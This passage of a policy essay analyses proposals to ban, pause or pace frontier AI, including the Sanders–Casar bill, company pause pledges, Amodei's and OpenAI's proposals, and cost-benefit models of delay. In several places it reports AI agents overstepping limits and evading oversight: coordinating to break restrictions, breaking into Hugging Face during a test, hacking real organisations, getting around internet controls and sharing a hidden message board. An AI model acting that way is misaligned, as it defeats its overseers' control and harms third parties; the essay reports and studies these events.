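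The trigger is the same compute threshold the EU uses to presume systemic risk, and ten times the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement. More than 30 models had passed it by mid-2025, so the pause would affect many projects. Like any fixed compute threshold, it would miss increasingly capable models as training methods improved, but the ban on precursor traits would still cover them because it doesn't depend on compute.

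The pause ends with an administrative event, so developers don't have to prove anything to end it, and no amount of safety research would end it sooner. The president would have a lot of influence over the timing. A president who opposed the pause could quickly fill the department with officials who would write lenient rules, while one who wanted it to last could leave posts empty.

Afterwards, a company would still need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call reports that the company would have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before public deployment. This is close to the combined development and deployment licences that Anderljung and colleagues described in 2023. How strict the system would be depends on standards that the department hasn't written.

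Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years for violations, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk says would force a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. They could also forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation, according to Tom's Guide.

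Both reckless and deliberate violations can lead to prison. In American criminal law, people are usually reckless if they know of a serious and unjustified risk and take it anyway. For example, an executive might approve a training run that she thinks has a 20 per cent chance of producing a system able to automate AI research. A rule against knowing violations might not cover her, because she doesn't know that she is breaking the law, but a rule against recklessness probably would if the system turned out to have that ability. Including recklessness makes the law more precautionary, because it punishes people for taking a known risk even if they were unsure of the result.

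The pause letter asked for systems that were safe beyond a reasonable doubt, whereas the Act would place the burden of proof on prosecutors, who would have to show beyond a reasonable doubt that an executive had broken the law.

| Question | *Statement on Superintelligence* | The Act's permanent ban | The Act's pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any attempt to develop superintelligence | A system that meets the definition or has a precursor trait | Training with 10²⁵ or more operations |
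| Harm threshold | None in the demand itself | None, since ability is enough | None |
| Remedy | Prohibition | Prohibition, destruction of superintelligence, prison | A halt, followed by licensing |
| Burden of proof | On whoever wants to build | On the prosecutor, about the violation | On no one until the pause ends, then on developers |
| Standard of proof | Broad scientific consensus | Beyond a reasonable doubt, in a criminal trial | For the department to decide |
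| Lifting condition | Consensus and public buy-in | None | A staffed department with clear rules |

### Known danger, or the strongest precaution?

Strong precaution forbids an activity until its proponent has shown that it is safe enough. The Act's permanent ban differs even from this, because no proof of safety, however good, would lift it. Uncertainty alone can't justify a permanent ban, because people may later find out whether superintelligence can be safe, and a rule based on their ignorance ought to change when they do.

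A simple calculation shows how large the possible loss must be to justify a permanent ban over one that ends when a system passes a safety test. Suppose a superintelligence is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, with a benefit B if it is safe and a loss L if it is dangerous. Researchers eventually devise a test that passes every safe system and wrongly passes a dangerous one with probability e. A ban that ends when a system passes the test has an expected value of 0.5B − 0.5eL. A permanent ban has an expected value of zero because it prevents both the benefit and the loss, so it is better only if L is greater than B/e. The loss must be more than 100 times the benefit if the test wrongly passes one dangerous system in 100, and more than a million times the benefit if it wrongly passes one in a million.

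Someone thinking of extinction might accept a factor of 100. But the argument for permanence weakens as the test improves, and a permanent ban would stay in place however good the test became. Its supporters need to believe that no test will ever be good enough, that superintelligence is certain to be disastrous, or that building it would be wrong even if it were safe. The first two are claims to knowledge about the technology and the third is a moral view, so none of them is an appeal to uncertainty.

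The bill's supporters argue both from precaution and from known danger. The Los Angeles Times quotes a precautionary argument from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't play such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, argues from known danger, since he considers an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. But he endorses a ban only "for the foreseeable future", so even his position doesn't obviously require a permanent one.

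Sanders calls AI an existential threat and says scientists have been clear about it, although many of them disagree. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he also told reporters that he would rather be accused of alarmism than be "asleep at the wheel", which suggests he accepts that he might be wrong.

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites recent, concrete incidents. More than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet and coordinated to break their restrictions, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. Anthropic and Meta also reported AI systems hacking into other organisations. These incidents make a good case for restricting present models, and because they have already happened, much of that case is preventive rather than precautionary. They support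 a permanent ban on far more capable AI only by extrapolation.

Casar says the bill would stop anyone from building "AI too powerful for humans to control", but it would ban any system that exceeds people in most domains, even if its makers could prove that they controlled it. A permanent ban would be easy to defend if it covered only systems that humans could not control.

Congress can repeal the "permanent" ban whenever it has the votes, without any evidence of safety. In practice, lifting the ban would take roughly the public buy-in that the October 2025 statement requires, but not the scientific consensus. A future Congress that wanted superintelligence for military reasons could end the prohibition while most scientists still thought it unsafe.

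Opponents focus on the benefits a ban would sacrifice. ITIF (2026), a Washington technology policy think tank, argues that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families. It is debatable whether those benefits require superintelligence, but the pause and the rules on precursors would affect the models that might deliver them sooner. The Alliance for Secure AI shares the sponsors' concern about superintelligence and praised them for taking it seriously, but asked for a more measured approach.

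Casar said some people, including in the tech industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The Act would make such agreements US policy and use export controls to support them. Its domestic ban would take effect even without them, whereas the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's plan depends on a coalition from the start. If an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone wherever it was built, a ban in one country delays the danger but can't remove it. Countries could instead agree to slow development without banning anything.

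### After the midterms

Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the Senate and House versions of the bill, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee after Democrats won both chambers in November. Both lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The sponsors had said that the bill should be a top priority if Democrats won. Another House Democrat, Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, has since called for a pause, regulation and a permanent ban.

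A Democratic majority makes hearings and votes more likely, but a law is still not likely, because President Trump can veto a bill and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. In September he told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". He was using the word loosely, since he had decided that federal documents should call all artificial intelligence "super intelligence".

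In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on superintelligence in September 2026. Backbench bills seldom become law unless the government gives them parliamentary time.

Casar now also wants a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement. He proposed it in an interview released on 11 November and thought it might attract some Republicans. He said the restriction would last until people have better control of the situation. Unlike the permanent ban, it would have a condition for being lifted, and that condition is closer to "justified confidence" than to public consent.

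Casar pointed to the Act when his interviewer asked how such a ban would work, but Reason notes that the Act mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. A definition will be hard to write because the bill's drafters would have to decide how much human involvement keeps AI-assisted research legal. In early November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though people were still involved in that work.

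## Pacing proposals and company pledges to stop

Well before Sanders and Casar drafted their ban, some AI companies voluntarily made conditional promises to stop. If a model reaches a stated level of ability before the safeguards for that level are ready, the company stops until they are. The company can keep building until its tests turn up something alarming, so such a pledge is much milder than a ban. But it does commit the company to halting, which California's SB 53 doesn't.

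In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI described how several companies could make the pledge together. Under their plan, developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails a test, its developer pauses some research and tells the other developers, who pause related work too. They study the ability, add precautions, and resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. Public pressure alone might hold companies to this, or they could sign an agreement or share a single auditor, or the law could require it.

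A company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, so it has a reason to set itself easy tests. If it tells the others when it fails a test and they all stop too, it loses less ground by failing. However, rivals who agree to hold back their products may be breaking competition law, which Alaga and Schuett consider a serious obstacle.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, also from 2023, included a promise to pause that didn't depend on anyone else. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle germs. A model reaches ASL-3 if, for example, it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook. Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to apply the safeguards for their level. In an emergency, however, Anthropic thought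 it might loosen these restrictions, such as if a rogue state were developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared such "if-then commitments" to the rough first version of a product, which a company releases early and then improves. He argued that mature risk management could take decades to develop, so critics should worry less about lack of rigour and more about how often companies revise their pledges and whether they settle the open questions. This is a decent defence of vagueness, but it depends on the revisions improving the pledges.

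### A pause that depends on competitors

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the central promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause because its safeguards were inadequate if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published plans for safety work and regular risk reports.

Suppose two companies adopt this rule, and their best models are a month apart. Each finds that its new model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and both lack the safeguards. Neither has to pause, because neither has a significant lead. If one were a year ahead, it would have to pause, but only until the other had nearly caught up, even if the safeguards were still missing.

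Anthropic's defenders can reply that a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. That is a serious argument, and OpenAI has also acted on it. Since April 2025 its Preparedness Framework has let it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But a pledge like this weakens in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

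### "Cannot rule out"

Companies have to decide what to do when tests for dangerous abilities are inconclusive, as they often are. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. It said it could no longer clearly rule out the danger, as it had for every earlier model. It added filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tightened security around the model's weights.

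Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web, as "High" for biological and chemical risk, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice do severe harm. In February 2026 the company gave GPT-5.3-Codex the same rating for hacking, again as a precaution.

A made-up trial shows how much the wording matters. Suppose a company pledges to add safeguards if a model raises novices' chances of completing a dangerous laboratory task by at least 25 percentage points. In its trial, four of 20 novices succeed with the model, and two of another 20 succeed without it. The estimated gain is 10 points, with a margin of error of about 22 points either way, so the true gain could be as high as 32 points. The trial neither shows nor rules out a gain of 25 points. A company that waits for proof would add no safeguards, but one that follows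 Anthropic's reasoning would add them. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the margin would shrink to about 7 points, so the company could rule out a gain of 25 points and leave the safeguards off.

"Cannot rule out" is therefore a strongly precautionary standard on the burden of proof, because missing evidence counts against the model. It also gives a company a reason to run bigger trials. But the developer has to convince only itself. Nobody outside Anthropic had to agree with its decision in 2025 or could have overruled the company if it had decided that it could rule the danger out.

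The remedy is also mild, since companies still sell the model, which is probably why they have been willing to act on so little evidence. If they had to withhold any model whose risks they could not rule out, they might conclude more often that they could rule them out.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated "High" needs safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical for hacking. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical, and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers has access to the model's full abilities.

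The release came less than four weeks after the warning. The safeguards may have been good enough to justify this, but OpenAI itself decided when to issue the warning, what rating to give and whether the safeguards were adequate.

### From pausing to pacing

A company can also slow down without stopping. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers might agree to limit how much the ability of the best models grows each year. The idea got little further until July 2026, when employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) describes the letter as a call to prepare for slowing down in case that becomes necessary. Preparing stops nobody's work, so it puts no burden on developers and needs no condition for lifting it. It leaves the trigger for an actual slowdown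 to be decided later.

A candidate came soon after, in July, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Investigators then learned that models in training at OpenAI had for months shared what amounted to a message board. Mowshowitz reports that many people became far more alarmed as these details came out.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down, the attack in September and the fact that AI had begun to speed up AI development. He conceded that the agents had hurt no one and done little economic damage. But he worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. As with the incidents behind Sanders's bill, only the extrapolation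 from the attack to something worse is precautionary.

Amodei thought the 2023 pause letter made little sense because nobody could have used the time. The models were too simple then, and studying them to learn how to control later ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models well worth studying and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is Gollier and Treich's idea of precaution again, with the sensible condition that people must be able to learn something while they wait.

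His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Under pacing, companies could keep training models but would take "adequate time" to make them safe, and evaluators would confirm it. He didn't specify how much time is adequate.

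Sam Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Neither endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. Altman went further than Amodei in one respect. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that he told the UN Security Council that developers shouldn't train AI systems without a strong case that the systems would stay under human control. That would put the burden of proof on developers before training begins, although "strong" could be interpreted in many ways.

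### Amodei's five principles for a law

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons was that he believes companies can build AI safely, and he added that if Anthropic "ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

That pledge is also conditional, but it lets the company continue while uncertain and stop only once it is convinced that it can't build AI safely. In his newsletter thezvi, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to notice in time.

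The law would apply only to companies at the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) set out its five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, as well as before release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
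2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and national security, and for loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who would work alongside its staff as supervisors do in some banks.
4. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to help build its successors, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
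5. The government would block companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of ability unless safety had improved to match. An agency would set the levels, and Amodei proposes no values.

The second principle resembles the blocking power that Anthropic proposed in June, except that it clearly covers training and internal use. As Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) summarises it, officials would still have to find a risk unacceptable and follow a defined administrative process. The fifth principle is more precautionary because, above the agency's threshold, a developer without the required safety improvements has to stop. How strict it is depends on numbers that haven't been set yet.

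The waiting period has the strongest trigger of the five. It applies whenever a model is much more capable than the last one, even if the model shows no sign of danger. But the wait ends on a fixed date unless the agency intervenes, so an agency that is short of staff or evidence would probably let it lapse. Companies might also improve their models in steps too small to trigger the wait, unless the law added the steps together.

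Amodei compares the waiting period to the control rods that keep a nuclear reactor from running away. The wait limits how often a new model can contribute to its successor. Even if the rest of the work took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four rounds a year and a 60-day wait about six. If each round doubled the speed of research, that speed would still rise 16-fold in a year under the 90-day wait (2⁴) and 64-fold under the 60-day wait (2⁶). These are upper limits, because training a model takes months. Still, they lend support to a complaint by Andrew Yoon of the safety non-profit CivAI, reported by Common Dreams, that nothing in the proposals would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". A better argument for the wait is that it would give people two or three months to study each model before using it to develop the next one.

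### What Anthropic did in the meantime

Anthropic has started with a shorter wait of 14 days. It also postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of learning from a huge body of text, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted this. The company used the time to move staff to security work and to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

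This is fairly pure precaution, because Anthropic acted without any specific sign of danger. It probably also went beyond its own policy. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A company with so small a lead could argue that version 3.0 of the policy didn't oblige it to pause.

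The delay is also limited. Smaller research projects continued, and UA.News reports that they will make up for some of the lost time. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic alone will decide in January whether it has done enough.

### OpenAI's cap on superintelligence

OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's essay. The proposal doesn't mention him and builds on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published on 22 November, though most of the press treated it as a reply to Amodei (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026).

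OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people AI may become. To pass each threshold of ability, a developer would have to show that it has sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, it would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing. On paper, this is stricter than Amodei's waiting period, because the burden of proof is on the developer and the condition for lifting each limit is fairly clear.

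OpenAI also thinks that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were far beyond our understanding. A developer that had solved alignment would therefore still have to respect the limit. It could go further only as confidence in safety techniques increased and people became more capable.

OpenAI suggests measuring ability with perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a better model that gives it one in two has a perplexity of 2. Unlike a compute threshold, a trigger based on perplexity would reflect improvements in training methods.

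But a company can train a finished model to hack or to plan without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so perplexity alone could miss the abilities that matter most. Perplexity also depends on which text the model predicts. According to UA.News, Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

The bigger gap is enforcement. OpenAI doesn't explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over the future, and it asks every frontier laboratory to promise the same. Nobody could tell whether a company had kept that promise without knowing who decides that control is at stake. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reports that Altman called the limits "a high-level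 idea" whose details will matter a lot.

| Proposal or pledge | Trigger | Burden of proof | Lifting condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coordinated Pausing* | A failed test at any participating company | On developers | Agreed safety thresholds |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | A dangerous ability without the safeguards for it | On Anthropic, to itself | The safeguards are in place |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | The same, but only with a significant lead | On Anthropic, to itself | Safeguards, or the loss of the lead |
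| Employees' letter | Left for later | On nobody | None needed |
| Amodei, September | Faster progress and the Hugging Face attack | On companies, with evaluators to confirm | "Adequate time" |
| Amodei's waiting period | A much more capable model | On nobody at first, then on the agency | 60 to 90 days, unless the agency extends it |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | A model above the agency's threshold | On the developer | Safety improvements to match |
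| OpenAI, November | A threshold based partly on perplexity | On the developer | "Sufficient safeguards", starting with monitoring |

### The pauses of 2026

Companies stopped work several times in 2026, which gives some evidence of how such pledges operate. Axios and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describe the company's pauses in August. Anthropic announced its pauses at the end of that month, after disclosing that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. The Press Trust of India and the Associated Press covered OpenAI's September pause, and Reuters covered the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra.

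| What stopped | What set it off | How long | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's work on Astra under weak controls, August | A capability finding ("cannot rule out" Critical) | Until the work met the new controls | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models, August | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest planned run | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's external hacking tests and riskier training environments, August | Apparently the three break-ins | Several weeks for the training environments | Anthropic |
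| OpenAI's training and testing of its most capable models, September | An agent that got around internet controls on 20 September | Until OpenAI was confident in added safeguards | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Failed tests of whether it stayed within its authorised scope | No fixed term | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's pretraining, November | No incident | At least six weeks | Anthropic |
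| Anthropic's general release of new frontier models, autumn | Weaknesses in flagging misuse | Until Anthropic gets better at it | Anthropic |

The Associated Press instead linked the September pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. On either account, the pause followed an incident. So did the pause after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI also halted a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

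Under the conditional pledges, a company was supposed to stop when a test revealed a dangerous ability, before anything happened. The "cannot rule out" decision on Astra and the shelving of its successor roughly followed that order. The longer interruptions to training in the summer and September came after AI systems had got out of bounds, so they would have been too late if the first incident had been a catastrophe.

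No outsider had the power to end or extend any of these pauses, and rivals weren't obliged to match them. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI says it made its September decision at "a real competitive cost" and without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. But The Washington Post found, according to The Tribune, that OpenAI and Anthropic had both kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slower pace.

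### Too weak, or too convenient

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, think Amodei's whole approach will fail. According to Common Dreams, they argue that regulators can't judge models one at a time because nobody knows how to reliably predict what a model might do in future. They say companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". This is a strong argument against the second principle, which depends on testers recognising an unacceptable risk. It is weaker against the waiting period, which applies whatever the tests find.

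Casar and Sanders answered the November essay by calling again for their ban. Mowshowitz agrees with many of the five principles but doubts that they would constrain companies enough, because a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed little. He also thinks that the embedded evaluators have not received the full access that the companies promised, because even well-meaning companies have trade secrets to protect. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country, which would clarify whether his objection is to stopping alone. If Amodei wouldn't favour such a pause, Mowshowitz thinks he should defend that view without mentioning China.

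Other critics think the proposal serves Anthropic's commercial interests. Anthropic went public on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei asked Congress to regulate its industry, and raised $81.3 billion, UA.News reports. Hot Air, a conservative site, argues that Anthropic, its investors and its allies in the effective altruism movement control the network that the outside evaluators would come from. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that only rich companies can afford to comply with such rules and that Amodei has no plan for keeping the regulators honest.

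It is reasonable to worry about the evaluators' independence, because few organisations can do this work. Using government testers, which the second principle allows, would partly address this concern. The charge that Amodei wants to hold back his rivals fits the proposals less well, because the law would exempt smaller companies and a waiting period would most disadvantage the company with the best model. Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, believes Amodei is sincere because he was calling for safety rules long before he had the power to impose any. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok adds that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public.

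Anthropic's lobbying is harder to reconcile with the November essay. In October someone leaked a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI describes it as the only federal bill that Anthropic has backed. According to Common Dreams, it would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they threatened imminent catastrophic harm. That standard puts a heavy burden on the regulator, while the essay proposes nearly the opposite. One of the company's lobbyists has since promised to revise the draft.

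The president would also probably veto a strong law. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on such questions, thinks Congress should begin with measures that both parties already support. One of these is a conditional stop, which would require companies to protect their models from theft before training more powerful ones. He doesn't expect such measures to be enough, and thinks overcoming a veto would take another shock at least as large as the Hugging Face attack.

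To test whether Anthropic means what Amodei writes, Bullock suggests that someone draft the strong federal bill Amodei's essay describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill. He predicts that the company will oppose it, and says he would love to be wrong.

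## Whether delay passes its own precautionary test

If a pause on AI could itself cause deaths, then a strong precautionary rule seems to forbid the pause as well. Sunstein made the same kind of objection in 2003, writing about arsenic, nuclear power and genetically modified food. He argued that strong precaution "leads in no direction at all", because regulating, not regulating and every step in between carry some risk.

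He describes two ways restrictions do harm. They can deprive people of benefits, as when a government requires long trials before a drug goes on sale and patients die waiting for one that works. They can also create substitute risks. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal, and some of the materials that replace asbestos cause cancer.

Sunstein attributes the appeal of strong precaution to psychology. People feel losses more than equal gains, assume that nature is benign, fear whatever comes easily to mind, and neglect both probabilities and side effects. They therefore notice only some of the risks, and precaution seems to mean avoiding those. Someone who can picture a rogue AI, but not the patients whom an earlier cure would have saved, will think that precaution obviously favours a pause.

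A defender of strong precaution can answer part of the objection by raising the harm threshold. If the rule covers only disasters that could end civilisation, a six-month wait for better software is too small a harm to count. But raising the threshold doesn't help if the pause could itself make such a disaster more likely.

### Four ways a pause could do harm

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or even a campaign for one, could backfire. He explains how each might happen but gives no data on how likely it is. The evidence for the four main dangers varies a lot.

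**Lost benefits.** About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of these deaths, postponing it by six months would mean about 31 million more deaths. The daily death toll is well established, but the claim that superintelligence would prevent these deaths is a forecast about a technology nobody has built. Doctors and scientists could also still use existing models during a pause on new ones.

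**Rivals.** Google kept releasing models in the autumn of 2026 while OpenAI and Anthropic were holding some of theirs back. Stricter European rules may be one reason the United States is well ahead of Europe in AI, along with America's deeper capital markets and its immigration. So there is some evidence that companies and countries that hold back lose ground to rivals. The argument against a pause also depends on whoever takes the lead being more dangerous, and there is much less evidence for that. A pause that included every rival would solve the problem if they all complied, but Bostrom thinks some might cheat.

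A pause could lead to a larger jump when it ends, because chips and training methods may keep improving in the meantime. If together they made training three times as effective each year, a laboratory could take a ninefold jump at once after a two-year pause, instead of two threefold steps with a year to study each. Nobody has observed such a jump, because there has never been a general pause. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would reduce the danger by also restricting research on better training methods, but that requires more policing.

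**Concentrated power.** The same draft would require monitoring of even small clusters of AI chips. Bostrom worries that the system for enforcing a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism, and that an exemption for national security would move AI development into the armed forces. Such an exemption is realistic, since the EU AI Act already has one. The rest is conjecture, and an unrestricted race might also concentrate power in its winner.

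### When a delay is worth its cost

Suppose that a delay does society 1 unit of harm and a catastrophe does 1,000. The delay is worth it if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. If it cuts the probability from 2 per cent to 1.7 per cent, it prevents 3 units of expected harm and causes 1.

Now suppose that the delay also lets a careless rival take the lead, which adds 0.25 points to the probability. The delay then reduces the probability by only 0.05 points on net, which is worth half a unit, so it does more harm than good.

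Supporters of a pause could reply that extinction is far worse than 1,000 units. Sometimes that changes the answer:

| Cost of catastrophe | Risk the delay removes | Risk the delay adds | Net gain from delaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3 points | None | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 points | 0.25 points | −0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3 points | 0.25 points | 499 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3 points | 0.35 points | −501 |

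Higher stakes make the benefits lost by waiting trivial in comparison, which answers objections based only on those losses. But they also magnify any risk that the delay adds, so if a pause would make extinction more likely, the severity of extinction weakens the case for pausing.

People can agree on this arithmetic and still disagree about pausing, because they dispute every input. Estimates of extinction risk are unreliable, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. The risk a delay adds depends on who joins it, and the risk it removes depends on what researchers can learn in the meantime. Amodei thinks they could have learned very little in 2023 but could learn a great deal now.

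How much a delay has to reduce the risk of extinction depends on whose lives count. If a six-month delay would cause 31 million deaths and extinction would cause eight billion, the ratio is about 1 to 260, so the delay has to reduce the risk by about 0.4 percentage points to break even. If a trillion future people count as well, a reduction of 0.003 points is enough.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

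Bostrom's paper counts only people now alive. He thinks building superintelligence is less like playing Russian roulette than like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live, or 1,400 if superintelligence keeps everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. On these assumptions, launching it immediately raises life expectancy if the probability that it kills everyone is below about 97 per cent, since a 3 per cent chance of living another 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years.

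In a footnote, Bostrom lets x stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The same calculation would then justify killing 97 per cent of people so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept that, so average life expectancy can't be the only thing that matters.

He doesn't recommend launching at a 97 per cent risk if waiting would make the launch safer. In his basic timing model, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the safety work saves more expected life than is lost to ordinary deaths that year. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth every year, his formula implies that it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. Another year would then reduce the risk by about 2 points, but about 2 per cent of people would die in that year who would otherwise have survived the launch. A society that starts with a 50 per cent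 risk should therefore wait about nine years, one that starts with 20 per cent about eight months, and one that starts with 5 per cent not at all.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. The 2023 letter proposed nearly the opposite, since it would have paused training and left finished models on sale. Bostrom's approach assumes that developers can contain a finished system while people study it, but OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face when they were only supposed to be taking a test.

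Leaving out future people makes a large difference to the best launch date. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse the timing that minimises existential risk as well, but that this work "might never get done". For a rough estimate, suppose that people care only about whether humanity survives, and that other disasters have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending it each year. With the same safety progress, the best time to launch is when the risk from launching has fallen to about 1 per cent. A society that starts at 20 per cent should then wait about 29 years.

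In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) studied this kind of trade-off and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He thought selfish people who valued their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

Haggstrom was 58 when he wrote *Full speed ahead*, old enough that Bostrom's argument should already have had some appeal to him. Yet he calls accelerating AI "abhorrent" in the present circumstances and fears that it will kill him before he is 65.

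### Wrongly stopping and wrongly permitting

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, treats regulation as a choice between two errors, stopping a harmless technology or permitting a harmful one. Kaivanto, an economist at Lancaster University, analyzes this choice with signal detection theory, a statistical method for making decisions from noisy evidence. His working paper has not been peer-reviewed.

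In his model, the regulator gives each technology a danger score and stops it if the score is above some cutoff. The cheapest cutoff depends on this ratio:

(chance that it is harmless × cost of wrongly stopping it) ÷ (chance that it is harmful × cost of wrongly permitting it)

The lower the ratio, the less evidence of danger the regulator should need before stopping something. If the costs are again 1 and 1,000, and there is a 1 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, the ratio is about 0.1.

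The best cutoff depends on how well the test separates dangerous models from harmless ones. If dangerous models score only half a standard deviation higher on average, the best cutoff is so low that practically every model fails, and the regulator might as well stop them all without waiting for the results. If they score four standard deviations higher, the best cutoff stops 99.5 per cent of dangerous models and only 8 per cent of harmless ones.

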